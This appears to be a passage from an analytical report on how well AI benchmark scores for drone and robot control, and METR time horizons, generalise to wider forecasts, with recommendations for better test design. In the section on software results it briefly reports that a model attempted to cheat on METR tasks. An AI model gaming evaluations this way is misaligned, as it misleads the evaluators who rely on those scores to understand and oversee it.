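MissionBench tests whole missions in more varied scenes. For *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 120 missions in five simulated environments, including a city, a forest and a savannah. The model gets one instruction, such as to read a sign, look closely at a burning ship, drop a package beside a tent or follow a road. It then flies the drone by direct control. They tested 22 models on 30 of the missions, three times each. Two people also flew with the models' restricted controls, and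 three flew with a keyboard.

| Type of mission | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People with the models' controls | People with a keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting (17 missions) | 48% | 89% | 92% |
| Inspection (7) | 19% | 46% | 71% |
| Manipulation (3) | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Patrol (3) | 33% | 17% | 89% |
| All 30 | 35% | 70% | 84% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, and most of the other models succeeded on fewer than one mission in ten. Gemini completed about half of the reporting missions but none of the three manipulation missions, although it covered 86 percent of the distance to the target in those on average. Three missions are too few to show that manipulation is always this hard, but they are enough to show that the reporting score doesn't apply to manipulation.

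Models' scores on one part of a mission were also a poor guide to their performance on the whole mission. The researchers gave the models the first picture from each of ten missions and asked them to mark the target and estimate its distance. Accuracy at marking the target correlated at only 0.46 with progress on the missions, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in progress between models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged distances best but succeeded on only 3.3 percent of missions.

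Opus 4.6 was the same model that had done so well on Holder's test. Part of the reason for the difference must be that it wrote programs in Holder's test but chose single movements in MissionBench. Still, both tests measure how well a model controls a simulated drone, and a forecaster who had treated "drone skill" as one ability would have been badly wrong about one of them.

All 22 models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so 35 percent probably understates what the best models can do now. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 9 percent of missions and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on 35 percent. Google's robotics model rose from zero to 32 percent between versions 1.5 and 1.6. The upward trend in Drone-Bench therefore seems to extend to other drone work, although the scores themselves don't carry over.

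### Other machines and harder settings

Results for a humanoid robot are even more uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model made ten scored attempts at each of ten simulated household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. Every model walked the simulated humanoid to its goal in every attempt. But no model finished an attempt with a single item of laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack. Robots were already folding laundry during Holson's challenges, as Scientific American reported, so the laundry failures show a limit of language models controlling this humanoid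 rather than of robots in general.

When success rates differ this much between tasks, testing a few tasks gives only a very rough estimate of the overall average. Suppose the rates have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible if some tasks are at 100 percent and others at zero. The average over five tasks picked at random will typically be about 18 points away from the average over all such tasks, and the average over ten will be about 13 points away. Running each task a thousand times would hardly reduce these errors, because they come from the choice of tasks.

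Changing the machine can also change which part of the job the model has to do itself. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that the leading models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. A drone already has an autopilot that keeps it level, so a model's success at programming drones doesn't show that it could keep a walking robot upright.

Scores can fall just as sharply when the machine and the job stay the same but the setting gets harder. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test in which models write software to guide a simulated drone to a target. The test's nine settings differ in the target's movement, appearance and surroundings. The table shows the share of launches that succeeded in three of these settings and across all nine.

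| Model | Easiest setting | Harder setting | Much harder setting | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 8% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 0% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

In the hardest settings, even Opus 5 scored close to zero. These figures count every launch, including those made while a model was still correcting its software, so the finished programs may have done better. The whole test also took place in simulation, so it doesn't show how well any of the programs would work on a real drone.

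The easiest setting ranked the five models in the same order as all nine settings together, but its scores were a poor guide to their overall success rates. Dividing every score by the same number would not have fixed this, because Opus 5's score in the easiest setting was four times its overall score, while Kimi K3's was about nine times. One step up in difficulty reduced the score of Opus 5, the best model, to 47 percent, slightly below the score of Mythos 5, the third best, in the easiest setting.

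Drone-Bench has only one office, so nobody can draw such a curve for it. If that office is near the easy end of the range, GPT-6 Astra could still fail in most other buildings despite its successful flight there. Andon Labs could find out by adding people, worsening the light or requiring faster flight, one change at a time, and recording how much each lowers the score.

### Do physical tasks improve as fast as software tasks?

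Scores on different tests are hard to compare because a rise from 20 to 60 percent means something different on each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a common unit, the time a human expert takes to do a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in this unit, at which the model should succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks a model can do are, and the model itself may finish them much faster.

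METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its software tasks. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 80 percent of 12-minute tasks.

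In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the time horizons for programming, mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. The horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

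A shorter horizon affects a forecast very differently from a slower growth rate. If a skill's horizon is 50 times shorter than those of other skills but doubles every four months as theirs do, the skill stays about two years behind. If its horizon doubles every 20 months, the skill keeps falling further behind. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

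The driving trend doesn't show that physical tasks in general improve five times more slowly, because it comes from one product, Tesla's driving software. METR calculated it from the distance drivers reported between the times they had to take over, and those drivers may have used the system mainly where they expected it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check. Tesla's software is also a trained network that drives the car directly, so its rate of improvement is weak evidence of how fast coding agents will get better at programming machines.

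Holder's test of coding agents can be roughly compared with METR's trend. Most of the four tasks took Holder an hour or two, and by that trend the newest models should have passed about 80 percent of the time, but they passed about 60 percent. Holder thinks this is because most drone-control code is secret, while models can learn ordinary programming from huge amounts of public code. The result suggests that in early 2026 coding agents were somewhat worse at drone engineering than at other programming, but were improving at it quickly.

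Since then, some models have become better at controlling robots than their coding ability would suggest. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with higher coding scores mostly rated higher on its robot index too (rank correlation 0.81). But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points above what its coding scores predicted, which on Playground's scale makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times as high as expected. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above the trend, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was close to it.

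For two years, the best system's odds of beating π0, Playground's reference policy, doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. These doubling times aren't comparable with METR's, which are for the length of a task rather than the odds of winning a comparison. A forecast depends heavily on which period the forecaster extends. The best language model now completes about 10% of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots. Playground projects that this will rise to 90% within a year if the recent pace continues, or to about 25% at the slower pace of the past two years.

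### Even software results may not carry over

METR's measurements show how hard it is to generalise even from one software task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success on one two-hour task was therefore weak evidence that it could do a different one.

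In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Programs can check most of METR's other tasks, but judging a test design takes an expert.

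Work inside companies may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current pace of progress, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

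A model's horizon also depends on how METR calculates it. In July 2026, eWeek reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow tenfold from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

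Someone forecasting what drones can do would have a similar problem if they measured difficulty by flight time. A ten-minute flight along an empty corridor may be no harder than a one-minute flight, because the program does the same thing for longer. A ten-minute flight through six unfamiliar rooms would be rated as equal in difficulty to the ten-minute corridor flight, even though it could go wrong in many more places.

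### How evaluators choose tasks

Evaluators rarely pick tasks at random. A test can't show progress if every model scores zero or every model passes, so evaluators tend to choose tasks that the best models can almost do. Scores on those tasks rise fastest.

Suppose a new model improves equally on every task, in the sense that its odds of success are 7.4 times the old model's. A task with a 20 percent success rate rises to 65 percent, a gain of 45 points. A task at 1 percent rises to only 7 percent, and one at 99 percent can hardly rise at all. An evaluator who tested only tasks near 20 percent would report a large improvement, and someone who expected the same 45-point gain on a task at 1 percent would be off by 39 points.

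Holson also picked household challenges that seemed nearly within reach, so robots' rapid success at them is weaker evidence about household work in general than success at fifteen chores chosen at random from everything people do at home. METR similarly warns that benchmarks are probably easier for models than real work in the same field, because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to run and score, and companies can train models on exactly such tasks.

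Dividing a whole job into parts makes it somewhat harder to leave out tasks that models do badly. Andon Labs had to include Reconstruct even if models did badly at it, because the drone needed a map. Anthropic also chose the job for its practical uses and risks, not because models were close to doing it. But algorithms already existed for every part, which isn't true of all physical work. Other jobs may require something nobody knows how to program, and a model can't solve that by finding and adapting existing software.

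A test can also stop being representative after evaluators publish it. If developers train models to recognise office doorways because a well-known benchmark requires it, the models' scores on that benchmark will rise faster than their ability to navigate hospitals or building sites. Holder kept DroneBench's code private partly to avoid encouraging such training, but a developer could still build similar problems from the public description.

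Playground suspects that developers have begun to train language models specifically to use robots, which would explain why a few of them now do so much better at it than their coding scores predict. Its public data can't confirm this. Such training would be legitimate, and the models may have become better with many kinds of robots. But it would weaken any forecast that treats robot skill as a by-product of general progress, as Anthropic's explanation of the robot-dog results did. Progress could then speed up or slow down depending on whether companies chose to work on robots.

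Evaluators can check for narrow training by writing new tasks of the same kind after a model's release. If a model passes 90 percent of the published tasks and 85 percent of the new ones, the published score is still a fair guide. If it passes only 50 percent of the new ones, much of the apparent progress is specific to the test, provided the new tasks aren't harder. Evaluators could check the difficulty by having people or older models attempt both sets.

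### Tests that would support a wider forecast

The easiest improvement would be to spread the same number of flights over more buildings. Suppose a drone program succeeds on 70 percent of flights on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between offices. An evaluator who can run 100 flights has to decide where to fly them.

| Plan for 100 flights | Typical error in the estimated average |
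|---|---|
| 100 flights in one office | 20 points |
| 10 flights in each of 10 offices | 8 points |
| 1 flight in each of 100 offices | 5 points |

Spreading the same 100 flights over ten offices reduces the typical error by more than half. Using 100 offices reduces it further, but one flight in each wouldn't show whether a failure came from the office or from bad luck. Ten flights in each of ten offices is a reasonable compromise if you also want to know which offices cause failures.

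Some of the buildings should stay secret until the model has finished its software. Otherwise the model, or the people who prepare the test, may adjust the software to those rooms. Artificial Analysis similarly scores models on scenes they haven't practised in. Navaratnarajah and colleagues left 80 missions out of their main results, including some in two environments where they tested no models. They plan to use these missions to study further training, but they could also set some aside to check whether scores from the first three environments predict scores in the other two.

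Choosing tasks at random requires a list to choose from. For drones, evaluators could ask rescue teams, roof inspectors and warehouse managers to list every job they did in a month, then draw thirty at random. Models would score zero on some of them, and those zeros would have to stay in the average. The resulting trend would be less exciting than Drone-Bench's, but it would apply to a known set of jobs.

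Trying a model on several machines would test whether skill at programming one carries over to another. The robot dog would be a good candidate, because Anthropic had already found that programming it to fetch a ball was too hard for Opus 4.7. If success with a drone predicts success with other machines, GPT-6 Astra should be able to program the dog to fetch the ball. A forecaster could write down a probability for that before the test, and do the same for a robot arm and a wheeled robot.

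Writing forecasts down in advance matters because almost any result seems to fit a trend afterwards. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, a working week and the top of that range, though METR had changed its tasks by then. A forecast for new buildings or machines would need a list of the places and robots it covers, as well as numbers and a date, so that nobody could later exclude the ones where the model failed.
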